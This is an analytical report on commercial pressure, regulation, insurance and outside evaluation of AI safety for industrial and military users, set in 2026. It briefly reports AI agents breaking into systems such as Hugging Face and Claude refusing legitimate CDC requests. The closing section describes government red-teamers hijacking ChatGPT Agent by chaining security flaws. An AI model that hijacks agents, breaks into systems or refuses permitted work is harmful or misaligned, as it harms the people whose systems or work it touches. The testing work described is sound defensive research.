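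GPT-5.5 put more pressure on Anthropic by narrowing the advantage of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from general sale. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 for general sale in late April, with safeguards. In AISI's tests, it scored 3 out of 10 on the corporate range, matching Mythos Preview's score from a few weeks earlier.

Two dates in June are the hardest to reconcile with pure caution. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet built the safeguards needed to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that had. On 9 June it put Fable 5, the more heavily safeguarded counterpart to Mythos 5, on general sale. Anthropic had been strengthening those safeguards for at least a month, so it may have finished them that week, or the 2 June statement may already have been out of date when it was published. Pressure from GPT-5.5 could also explain the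 timing, but there is no direct evidence of that.

Later events fit the sceptical view less well. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber in November, it required separate approval even from Red customers, although Anthropic had opened Mythos 5.1 to individuals a month earlier. If rivals always had to match each other's access, one would expect OpenAI to have loosened its terms instead. Anthropic is also tightening the rules for Defense Access, its most widely available tier, which will require phishing-resistant login methods from 15 December. OpenAI has required them for its most permissive models since June.

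Competition thus probably affected how quickly the developers widened access more than whom they excluded. Neither company has published the dates when its safeguards passed its own tests or when managers decided to admit more customers, which would be better evidence. If managers regularly made those decisions before the safeguards passed and soon after a rival's launch, the sceptical view would be much stronger.

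## Do customers, insurers and regulators demand more caution?

Customers, insurers and regulators could each make a developer more careful even if its rivals are careless. A customer can refuse to buy, an insurer can refuse to pay for losses, and a regulator can forbid a sale. But business customers seem to care mostly about reliability, data security and price. In the best-documented negotiation over limits on a model's use, the US Department of Defense wanted fewer limits.

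### What buyers check

Industrial firms seldom publish what they ask a developer before signing a contract. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* names reliability, security and business value as the main difficulties for companies adopting AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* reports that some companies were reconsidering their AI spending and looking at cheaper models.

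Reliability and security are only part of safety, and a factory has little reason of its own to pay for protection against catastrophic misuse.

The US military's checks on Claude are public because of a lawsuit. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work. Before each new Claude model is deployed, the military and outside cloud companies test its security. They also give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its behaviour with a baseline and with human answers. Anthropic doesn't supervise these tests. A careful power company could run similar tests, but they check whether the model works and is secure, not what it might do when other people use it.

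Some customers complain that models are too cautious. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to let the CDC use the model for its work. A water company could have a similar problem if a model's safeguards misclassified its question about how chlorine gas spreads after a leak as planning for an attack.

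Anthropic and its industrial partners present its reputation for safety as a reason to buy Claude. It is unclear from the sales figures whether customers buy it for that reason. Axios credits Anthropic's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, who might have chosen its products because they suited them, regardless of safety. Revenue still grew quickly in the quarter when Anthropic disclosed Claude's break-ins, and growth may have slowed because of weaker models rather than the disclosure.

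This doesn't show that customers are indifferent to safety. Anthropic may still have looked like the safer choice, because OpenAI had disclosed nine days earlier that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The claim that customers demand more caution is most plausible for reliability and data security, which they have their own reasons to want. There is little evidence that they pay extra for protection against catastrophes.

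### What the Pentagon wanted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a department AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses".

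Anthropic's rules for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. According to the District Court, Anthropic agreed during the talks to drop most of the remaining restrictions but refused to drop those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

A customer persuaded Anthropic to offer looser terms, although the talks failed and the offer may never have taken effect. The dispute over the last two restrictions has drawn attention away from this concession.

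Amodei gave a different reason for keeping each restriction. He didn't think Claude was reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. An engineer might refuse to let a model control a relief valve for the same reason. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, an objection that would apply even if Claude never made a mistake.

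These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It couldn't see what the military asked Claude, so it might never have found out if the department had accepted the terms and then broken them.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI services contract. He met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

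If Anthropic refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) describes this label as normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

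Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Yet on 4 March, after the department had signed the designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about new contract wording and wrote "I think we are very close here". The email suggests the designation was at least partly a bargaining tool.

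### What OpenAI accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. According to its published account of the agreement, OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but named mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons as red lines. It relied on existing laws and department policies, cloud-only deployment, and its own safeguards and security-cleared staff to protect these lines. xAI had accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified systems earlier that week, according to Axios.

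OpenAI's approach has an advantage because safeguards in its own cloud system can block a request, which Anthropic's contractual limits could not do. Its weakness is that it relies on the law. If Amodei is right that the law permits kinds of AI surveillance that nobody had in mind when it was written, a promise to follow the law doesn't rule them out. In a memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's arrangement as "safety theater", but his judgment deserves somewhat less weight because he had just lost the customer to OpenAI.

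Competition made it easy for the department to punish a refusal, because other developers could take over the work. Hegseth said so himself, which is better evidence than the timing of OpenAI's deal. But Anthropic kept its two restrictions despite this pressure, knowing that a rival could replace it.

### Why two courts disagreed

The government had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a separate court. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the presidential order, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one of the designations. In April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, calling the harm to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

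| | San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the code on the armed forces | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | A supplier may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product, even without malice |
| Was the designation punishment for speech? | Yes | No, it followed from the failed negotiations |
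| Result | Unlawful | Upheld by two votes to one |

Lin found very little evidence for sabotage. The government had given its reasons in a four-page memo by Michael, and had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic had shown that it couldn't access, alter or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

The D.C. Circuit accepted a weaker kind of risk. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates. The judges had no reason to doubt that Anthropic meant well, but they held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

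The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, answered that the law doesn't cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). She has a good point, because a buyer who knows about a restriction can decide whether to accept it before buying, instead of perhaps discovering it in an emergency.

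Under the majority's ruling, the military can treat restrictions a developer trains into its model as a reason to ban it. Every developer trains its own models and could in theory alter a future version, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI if it ever fell out with the department. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company that threatens to cut off a customer for not paying its bills would also be a supply-chain risk.

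On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

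Full courts rarely grant requests for rehearing, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the D.C. Circuit to grant this one. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the government. Three cases are a small sample, but the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling also make a rehearing more likely than usual.

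Congress could settle the question first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), one spectator's account of a July hearing in San Francisco, reports that a defence spending bill would forbid the government from designating an American company for declining contract terms.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the District Court that more than 100 business customers had contacted it with fears and doubts about being associated with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the US Food and Drug Administration. This is the only lost work of its kind identified in the court record, and the value of that work is unknown.

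The larger figures are forecasts. Anthropic feared that the full set of restrictions would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Lin's ruling blocked many of those restrictions. Anthropic still claims it lost billions in missed business, but Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* notes that this is the company's own estimate and that no court has set an amount.

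Anthropic's total revenue more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, so it shows no obvious damage. The entire $200 million Pentagon agreement was worth little more than one day's revenue at the third-quarter rate. But a company growing this fast could lose a lot of business without its total revenue falling. A loss of $3 billion, for example, would equal about 9% of its revenue over the first nine months of 2026.

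The refusal may also have attracted customers who admired it, which would hide some of the loss. Separating these effects would require comparing Anthropic's sales to military contractors with its sales to similar companies that do no military work, before and after February. Anthropic hasn't published these figures.

Anthropic also warns in its prospectus that the dispute could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan. These would presumably protect customers against suddenly losing access to Claude. They could even reduce safety if they made Anthropic slower to withdraw a faulty model.

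### Is a factory like the Pentagon?

A supplier with a say in daily operations would alarm both a factory and the military. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders told the department at a December meeting to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond its usage policy. But the prospect of having to ask a supplier for an exception understandably worried the department, and an electricity company that needed an answer during a blackout would dislike it too.

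Industrial and military customers want to use AI for different purposes. A manufacturer has little use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, so the two disputed limits on these uses do not hinder it. It is more likely to disagree with a developer about refused requests, required approvals and the price of safeguards. Harm to people in a factory is accidental, and the owner may have to pay compensation. The military sometimes intends harm, and ordinary liability law restrains it much less.

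The government can also punish a supplier in ways an industrial customer can't. If Siemens dislikes Anthropic's terms, it can use another model, but it can't stop other companies from buying Claude. The Pentagon case is therefore good evidence of what happens when a very powerful buyer objects to a safety limit, but weak evidence of what most industrial buyers want.

The military's choice can still affect industrial firms that work for it. Under the designation that survived, contractors may have to identify where they use Claude in government work, report it, and stop using it if the department tells them to, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. For example, a machine shop might make parts for both tractors and army lorries and use Claude to write its quotes. It may be unclear whether the ban covers that office work, because it depends on the case. The shop might buy GPT for everything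 instead, and Anthropic would lose the shop's civilian work because of its policy on weapons.

The department's position had not softened by late November. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael again called the company a supply-chain risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (Freedom Bunker). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two limits in the court record.

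### Insurers may pull back

An insurer can reward caution with lower premiums, as fire insurers do for buildings with sprinklers. To do this for AI, it needs to know how often a model is wrong and how much a safeguard helps, but the companies selling industrial AI publish little about either.

Some insurers have prepared to exclude AI risks from their policies rather than demand more caution. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators to approve policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. AIG said it had no plans at that time to use its exclusion. Since January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered an optional clause that excludes injury and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability insurance.

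General liability insurance pays for harm to other people and their property. If a model's bad advice destroyed a factory's own boiler, the factory would claim under a different kind of policy. The new exclusions therefore matter most for harm to neighbours, customers and visitors.

An insurance exclusion could make a factory more careful, because the factory would have to pay the excluded claims itself. Suppose a model's advice creates a 1-in-200 chance each year of an accident that injures neighbours and leads to £10 million in claims. The expected cost is £50,000 a year. A safeguard that halves the risk saves £25,000 a year on average and costs £15,000.

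- If the insurer pays all claims and charges the same premium either way, the factory gains nothing by buying the safeguard.
- If the insurer cuts the premium by £25,000 for factories that have the safeguard, the factory buys it.
- If the insurer excludes AI, the factory would have to pay the claims itself, so it again has a reason to buy the safeguard.

The exclusion encourages caution only if the factory notices it and could afford to pay £10 million. A small firm that would go bankrupt after a much smaller claim has less to lose, and the injured neighbours might receive very little. An insurer that excludes AI also has no reason to inspect how the factory uses it.

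Insurance can do little to make a developer guard against disasters too costly for the whole insurance industry to cover, and Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such disasters are possible. Insurers might still make developers more careful about ordinary accidents, but the known exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, and would influence a developer only if those customers pressed it to be more careful.

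### What the EU will require

The EU's AI Act imposes its strictest practical duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, in road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Lawmakers explain that such a component, for example a system that monitors water pressure, directly protects infrastructure or people but isn't needed for the infrastructure to function.

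These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027. A separate set of duties applies to AI used as a safety component in products that have their own EU safety laws. In the Act as adopted, these products include machinery, lifts and pressure equipment. The EU has postponed this set by a year, to 2 August 2028.

The European Commission proposed the delay because the technical standards that companies need were late. It also presented the change as part of a package to make European business more competitive. Competition may therefore have weakened caution by influencing lawmakers, although the late standards would have caused trouble anyway.

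The Act divides duties between the "provider", which sells a high-risk system under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. If Hitachi sells a water company a pressure monitor built on Claude, Hitachi is the provider, the water company is the deployer, and Anthropic is a component supplier. If the water company instead connects Claude to its pressure alarms itself, it becomes the provider and takes on the heavier duties.

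| Company | Main duties in the EU | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Developer (such as Anthropic) | Give technical information to companies that build on its model; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents | Since August 2025 for new models |
| Supplier that builds the high-risk system (such as Hitachi) | Manage risks, test accuracy and robustness, provide logs and instructions, make human oversight possible, report serious incidents | December 2027 for critical infrastructure |
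| Operator (such as a water company) | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor it, keep its logs for at least six months | December 2027 for critical infrastructure |

The supplier must also have a written agreement with the developer, covering the information and technical access the supplier needs to meet its own duties. This could strengthen buyers' demands, because Hitachi would have to ask Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for evidence about their models, and it would be hard to use models from a developer that refused.

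If a high-risk system seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the supplier must tell the authorities within two days of becoming aware of it. But the Act lets suppliers assess for themselves whether their critical infrastructure systems comply, so nobody outside the company has to approve them beforehand.

The postponement may also free some systems from the duties for longer than 16 months. The Act as adopted exempted most high-risk systems already on the market when the duties began, unless their design later changed significantly. If the same exemption runs from the new date, a supplier that sells its monitor in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply to the same monitor a month later, which would give suppliers a commercial reason to hurry.

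### Guidance for plant operators

In December 2025, the American agency CISA and its partners published guidance that applies now but is only advisory. It warns against using language models for safety decisions and sets out four principles for operators of critical infrastructure. Operators should understand the particular risks of AI, consider whether a use in operational technology is justified, set up ways to govern and test the system, and build in human oversight and a safe way to fail.

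For a water company, the last principle might mean that staff can switch off the model and run the pumps by hand. They would have to practise this from time to time, because operators who have followed a model's advice for three years may have forgotten how to work without it.

The guidance also advises operators to demand that suppliers be open about how their products use AI, which could reveal whose model is inside a product. But it gives a small utility no legal right to an answer from a large supplier. It also leaves most of the work to the operator, which usually knows the least about the model.

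The guidance covers many uses of AI in a plant but is voluntary, whereas the EU Act will impose penalties on a much narrower set of uses.

### What nobody has to check

Employers must already keep their workplaces safe, and machinery must meet safety laws whether or not it uses AI. But these rules don't usually require anyone to test a language model before staff rely on it. For several of the products described earlier, no AI-specific rule seems to require such testing either, even after the EU's new dates.

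- Repair advice: a product such as IFS's Resolve suggests what is wrong with a machine and doesn't protect the machine directly, so it is probably not a safety component. The distillery that uses it isn't on the Act's list of critical infrastructure either.
- Business records: neither an assistant that writes up maintenance visits nor the scheduling software that uses its records is clearly a safety component, although a false entry could delay an inspection.
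- Control programs: once installed, the program that starts a pump is probably ordinary software in the eyes of the Act, even if a language model wrote it.
- Railways: the Act leaves most of its requirements for AI in trains and signalling to later rules under EU railway law. The December 2027 date therefore doesn't settle what Hitachi must check when it sells HMAX to a railway.

Hitachi and Siemens can replace one model with another, which is a further problem. In the EU, a substantial change to a high-risk system will require a new assessment. For other products, a supplier could replace Claude with a cheaper model overnight, and no AI law would require it to repeat its tests on old faults or tell the technicians.

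No one has to measure how well human reviewers work, either. The Act will require high-risk systems to allow effective oversight and operators to assign trained people to it, but it sets no minimum share of errors that those people must catch. The auditors promised in the White House accord will examine developers' controls, so they won't observe whether an operator still reviews recommendations carefully after approving 200 in a day.

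## What do independent assessments of safety practice show?

Several outside groups grade developers on safety, mostly by reading what the developers publish. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. In the July edition, Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+.

### How nine companies scored

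The institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. The evidence came from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades within each area and then across the six areas, counting an A as 4.0 and an F as 0.

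| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI's fall from C+ to C may mean very little. Its score was 0.02 below the 2.3 needed for a C+. If five experts graded an area, a C+ instead of a C from one of them would have raised OpenAI's overall score by about 0.01.

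xAI fell further, by at least 0.35, but this time it didn't return the survey, so the experts had less to go on. The institute also added two indicators, on safety incidents and on military use, which makes the two editions harder to compare.

The institute stopped collecting evidence seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, so the grades don't reflect the break-ins of summer 2026 or the pauses that followed.

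Some of the recommendations are more informative than the grades because they concern who makes the final decisions inside a company. The institute recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up their power to override its Safety Advisory Group. It also found it unclear which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. Executives are also responsible for sales, so commercial pressure could lead them to overrule a careful safety process.

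### What a grade measures

A grade mostly reflects what a company has disclosed. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful and struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. If two developers run the same tests before a release and only one publishes the results, that developer will probably get the better grade. A few indicators do measure behaviour, including four that use models' results on standard safety tests. But the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out.

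The institute concluded that the reassuring public messages of leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI didn't match their companies' commercial conduct, which is a reason to distrust published promises. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey of the field, adds that frontier developers are disclosing less and that independent tests don't always confirm what they report.

The institute's own opinions also affect the index. Companies get credit on one indicator for endorsing an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still test its models carefully.

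Other assessments rely on documents even more. SaferAI, a research non-profit, rates companies' published safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute took its four indicators for frameworks from SaferAI: how a company identifies risks, measures them against thresholds, reduces them, and assigns responsibility for them. SaferAI also supplied evidence, but the institute's experts did the grading, giving Anthropic a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. If SaferAI ranked the companies in the same order, that would support the institute's grades less than an independent assessment would, because the two share much of their material.

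Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses what AI developers disclose. Its evidence file on Anthropic, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, records, for instance, that the company tells website owners how to recognise and block its web crawler. That might matter to a newspaper, but it doesn't help a factory manager who wants to know whether Claude can read a gauge.

In Seoul in 2024, leading AI developers jointly pledged to write safety frameworks, and the Future of Life Institute has an indicator for this. Anyone can check that a framework exists, but checking whether staff follow it requires internal records. A developer can also weaken its framework and still be counted as having one.

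The institute has no separate indicator for the voluntary commitments that developers made at the White House in 2023, though several indicators overlap with them, such as those on outside testing and marking AI-generated content. Developers also promised to invest in protecting model weights from theft, but the institute says it can't assess this investment because companies rarely disclose it.

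### No indicator for power stations

None of the 37 indicators mentions critical infrastructure or industrial deployment in its title or description. The closest cover dangerous capabilities, including cyber-attack, and serious incidents involving a company's products. One of the benchmarks, Stanford's HELM AIR, is based on government regulations and company policies, so it may include some questions about infrastructure. Those questions would test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but they wouldn't measure how accurately it performs industrial tasks such as diagnosing a faulty pump.

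The new indicator on military use shows that an index can assess a company's work for one kind of customer. It covers what the company supplies to armed forces and which policies and safeguards govern that work. A similar indicator for industrial customers could cover which suppliers build on a developer's model, whether the model can act without approval, and how often its advice is wrong. Error rates would be the hardest to grade because developers and suppliers publish so little about them.

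### Do the grades follow commercial pressure?

Anthropic and OpenAI, which earn most of their revenue from selling AI, have the two highest scores. Google and Meta, which earn most of theirs from advertising, come next. If selling AI to businesses made developers careless, the companies most dependent on those sales should score worst. The comparison is rough, because no comparable figures for business revenue cover all nine companies.

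Anthropic and OpenAI, which depend on selling AI, average 2.47, against 1.67 for Google and Meta. Adding Mistral, a French start-up that also depends on selling AI and came last, lowers the first average to 1.76. The difference depends too much on one company to settle whether commercial pressure does harm.

Assessing more companies would help, but there aren't many more to assess. With nine companies, even a fairly strong correlation of 0.6 between commercial pressure and safety scores would not pass the usual test of statistical significance. The companies also differ in age, size, national law and model capability, and nine cases are too few to separate these influences. The companies copy one another's policies, so they are not fully independent cases.

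The direction of causation is also uncertain. Business customers like to see documentation, and a reputation for safety may help Anthropic win them. If so, Anthropic would publish more because it depends on these customers, and would score better as a result. Commercial pressure could therefore raise a company's grade whether or not it made the company's models safer.

Changes in the companies' pledges are slightly more informative than the ranking. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and that some of them cited competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it. The need for revenue from AI models is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Google and Meta, which have other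 income, did the same. Rivalry over who builds the most capable AI fits all four companies better.

### Accenture's two jobs

Embedded evaluators work inside the developer and could find out what documents leave out. Anthropic named its first on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei promised to bring them in. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) assigns the work to Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty will try to make Anthropic's models misbehave, test their safeguards, and assess whether they act as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in developing this kind of evaluation. That minimum is less than a week of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

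Accenture also earns money from Claude. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic To Embed Accenture Evaluators To Test AI Safety* reports that, under a 2025 partnership, Accenture is forming a group of 30,000 people trained on Claude to help its clients use AI, and that in March 2026 it announced a security product that runs on Claude. It is also one of Anthropic's sales partners. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no organisation has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

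If Faculty found that a new Claude model often conceals its mistakes, and Accenture was installing that model at a carmaker, publishing the finding would embarrass a business partner and alarm Accenture's client. The evaluators would know which result was welcome, so nobody would have to order them to keep quiet. Anthropic also pays for the evaluation directly, so it could presumably choose another evaluator next time.

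Accenture is big enough to survive losing the contract. Bloomberg's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026) puts its quarterly revenue at $18 billion. If Anthropic's whole billion went to Accenture in equal yearly parts, it would be about 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue. But Accenture has more to lose than that 0.3%, because it expected its total revenue to grow by only 3% to 5% over the year, while its work with partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir more than doubled.

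Accenture made a similar sales deal with OpenAI a few days before its deal with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). Having both deals makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but gives it a stake in companies buying frontier AI, whichever developer they choose.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, under these conditions, evaluators should not belong to frontier developers, have other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on the findings. Accenture seems to fail the condition about other business. Its fee may be acceptable, since the researchers objected only to payment tied to results.

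Anthropic set a similar standard in October, when it listed four conditions for evaluators of frontier models, including economic and operational independence from the company they evaluate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Accenture does not seem to meet that condition, since it sells projects built on Claude.

Anthropic has announced some safeguards. It may appoint other evaluators, who could catch what Faculty misses, and it wants long-term funding to come from governments or a common pool, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. A pool would remove the problem of the fee but not the problem of the consulting work. To remove that too, Accenture would have to stop selling Claude, or at least keep its evaluators' pay and promotion entirely separate from sales.

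Faculty can't delay a model. Anthropic will keep training and releasing models while evaluators work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

### Why use such a large firm?

In October Anthropic gave six people from the non-profit METR access much like an employee's. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that bank examiners work in teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience behind them.

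In a hypothetical month, 3,000 documents bear on a developer's risks, and each evaluator can read 100 closely. Reading them all would take thirty evaluators. Six evaluators would read 20% of them. If they chose the documents at random, they would miss a problem recorded in only one document 80% of the time, and a problem recorded in five documents about a third of the time.

Anthropic says it chose Accenture partly for its knowledge of how companies use AI at work. This knowledge could matter for factories and utilities, because a consultant who has watched technicians follow a model's advice might think of tests that a specialist in catastrophic risk would not. But the tasks announced so far concern Anthropic's models and safeguards and don't include visits to customers' plants.

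Small evaluators can be a security risk too. METR disclosed in August that it had two notable security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models. An evaluator with the same access to unreleased models as a developer's own employees would be a more attractive target.

No single evaluator needs to be both large and independent. A large firm could do the routine checking, while a smaller one without commercial ties chooses what to check and publishes the conclusions. Anthropic is using both types of evaluator but hasn't said it will divide the work this way.

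### METR at Anthropic, and four assessors at OpenAI

METR takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *Featured Research*, though developers including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens. Critics, including former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. These ties seem a smaller problem than a consulting business that grows with Claude's sales, but they may still influence what METR's staff find plausible.

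OpenAI announced its arrangement with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, which makes it sound more like a supplier than an inspector, although it will also publish its findings.

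The table compares the best-described arrangements. Details for Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Details for Apollo come from thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publishing |
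|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have them; no customer data or model architecture | No veto; Anthropic can remove narrowly defined information, and METR can publicly dispute this |
| Faculty (Accenture) at Anthropic | Employee-like access announced in September; more limited than METR's in October | More restricted than METR's in October |
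| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, data and monitoring records; substantive talks with pre-approved staff | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable |

By October, the evaluator with the bigger conflict of interest also had less freedom to publish. METR's terms at Anthropic are the strongest of the three, but Anthropic may not have offered them readily, since Reuters had reported earlier the same week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

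OpenAI's terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in an NPR report that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had cut a test short, OpenAI could decline to confirm this, and Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined.

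OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. But it linked the programme to its obligations under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge, which thezvi reads as a retreat from that stronger promise.

Anthropic's example probably helped bring evaluators into OpenAI, but it had less effect on the details, which determine how much evaluators can learn. California added to the pressure by suing OpenAI around the time of the announcement, accusing it of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

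Even METR can't see much of industrial deployment. Its staff don't have access to customer data, so they can't read what Claude told a technician about a rattling pipe or compare that advice with the fault eventually found. This restriction protects the customer's secrets, and an industrial firm might refuse to buy without it. An evaluator could still get the information if the customer agreed to share it.

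### Government testers

Government institutes have no consulting business that could bias their assessments. OpenAI has voluntary testing agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute. The British institute's simulated attacks on industrial systems are the closest any of these evaluators has come to testing under factory conditions.

In 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws, which they at first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method of hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent and impersonate the user on websites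 where they were logged in. If the user was logged in to a factory's ordering system, the attacker could presumably have placed orders.

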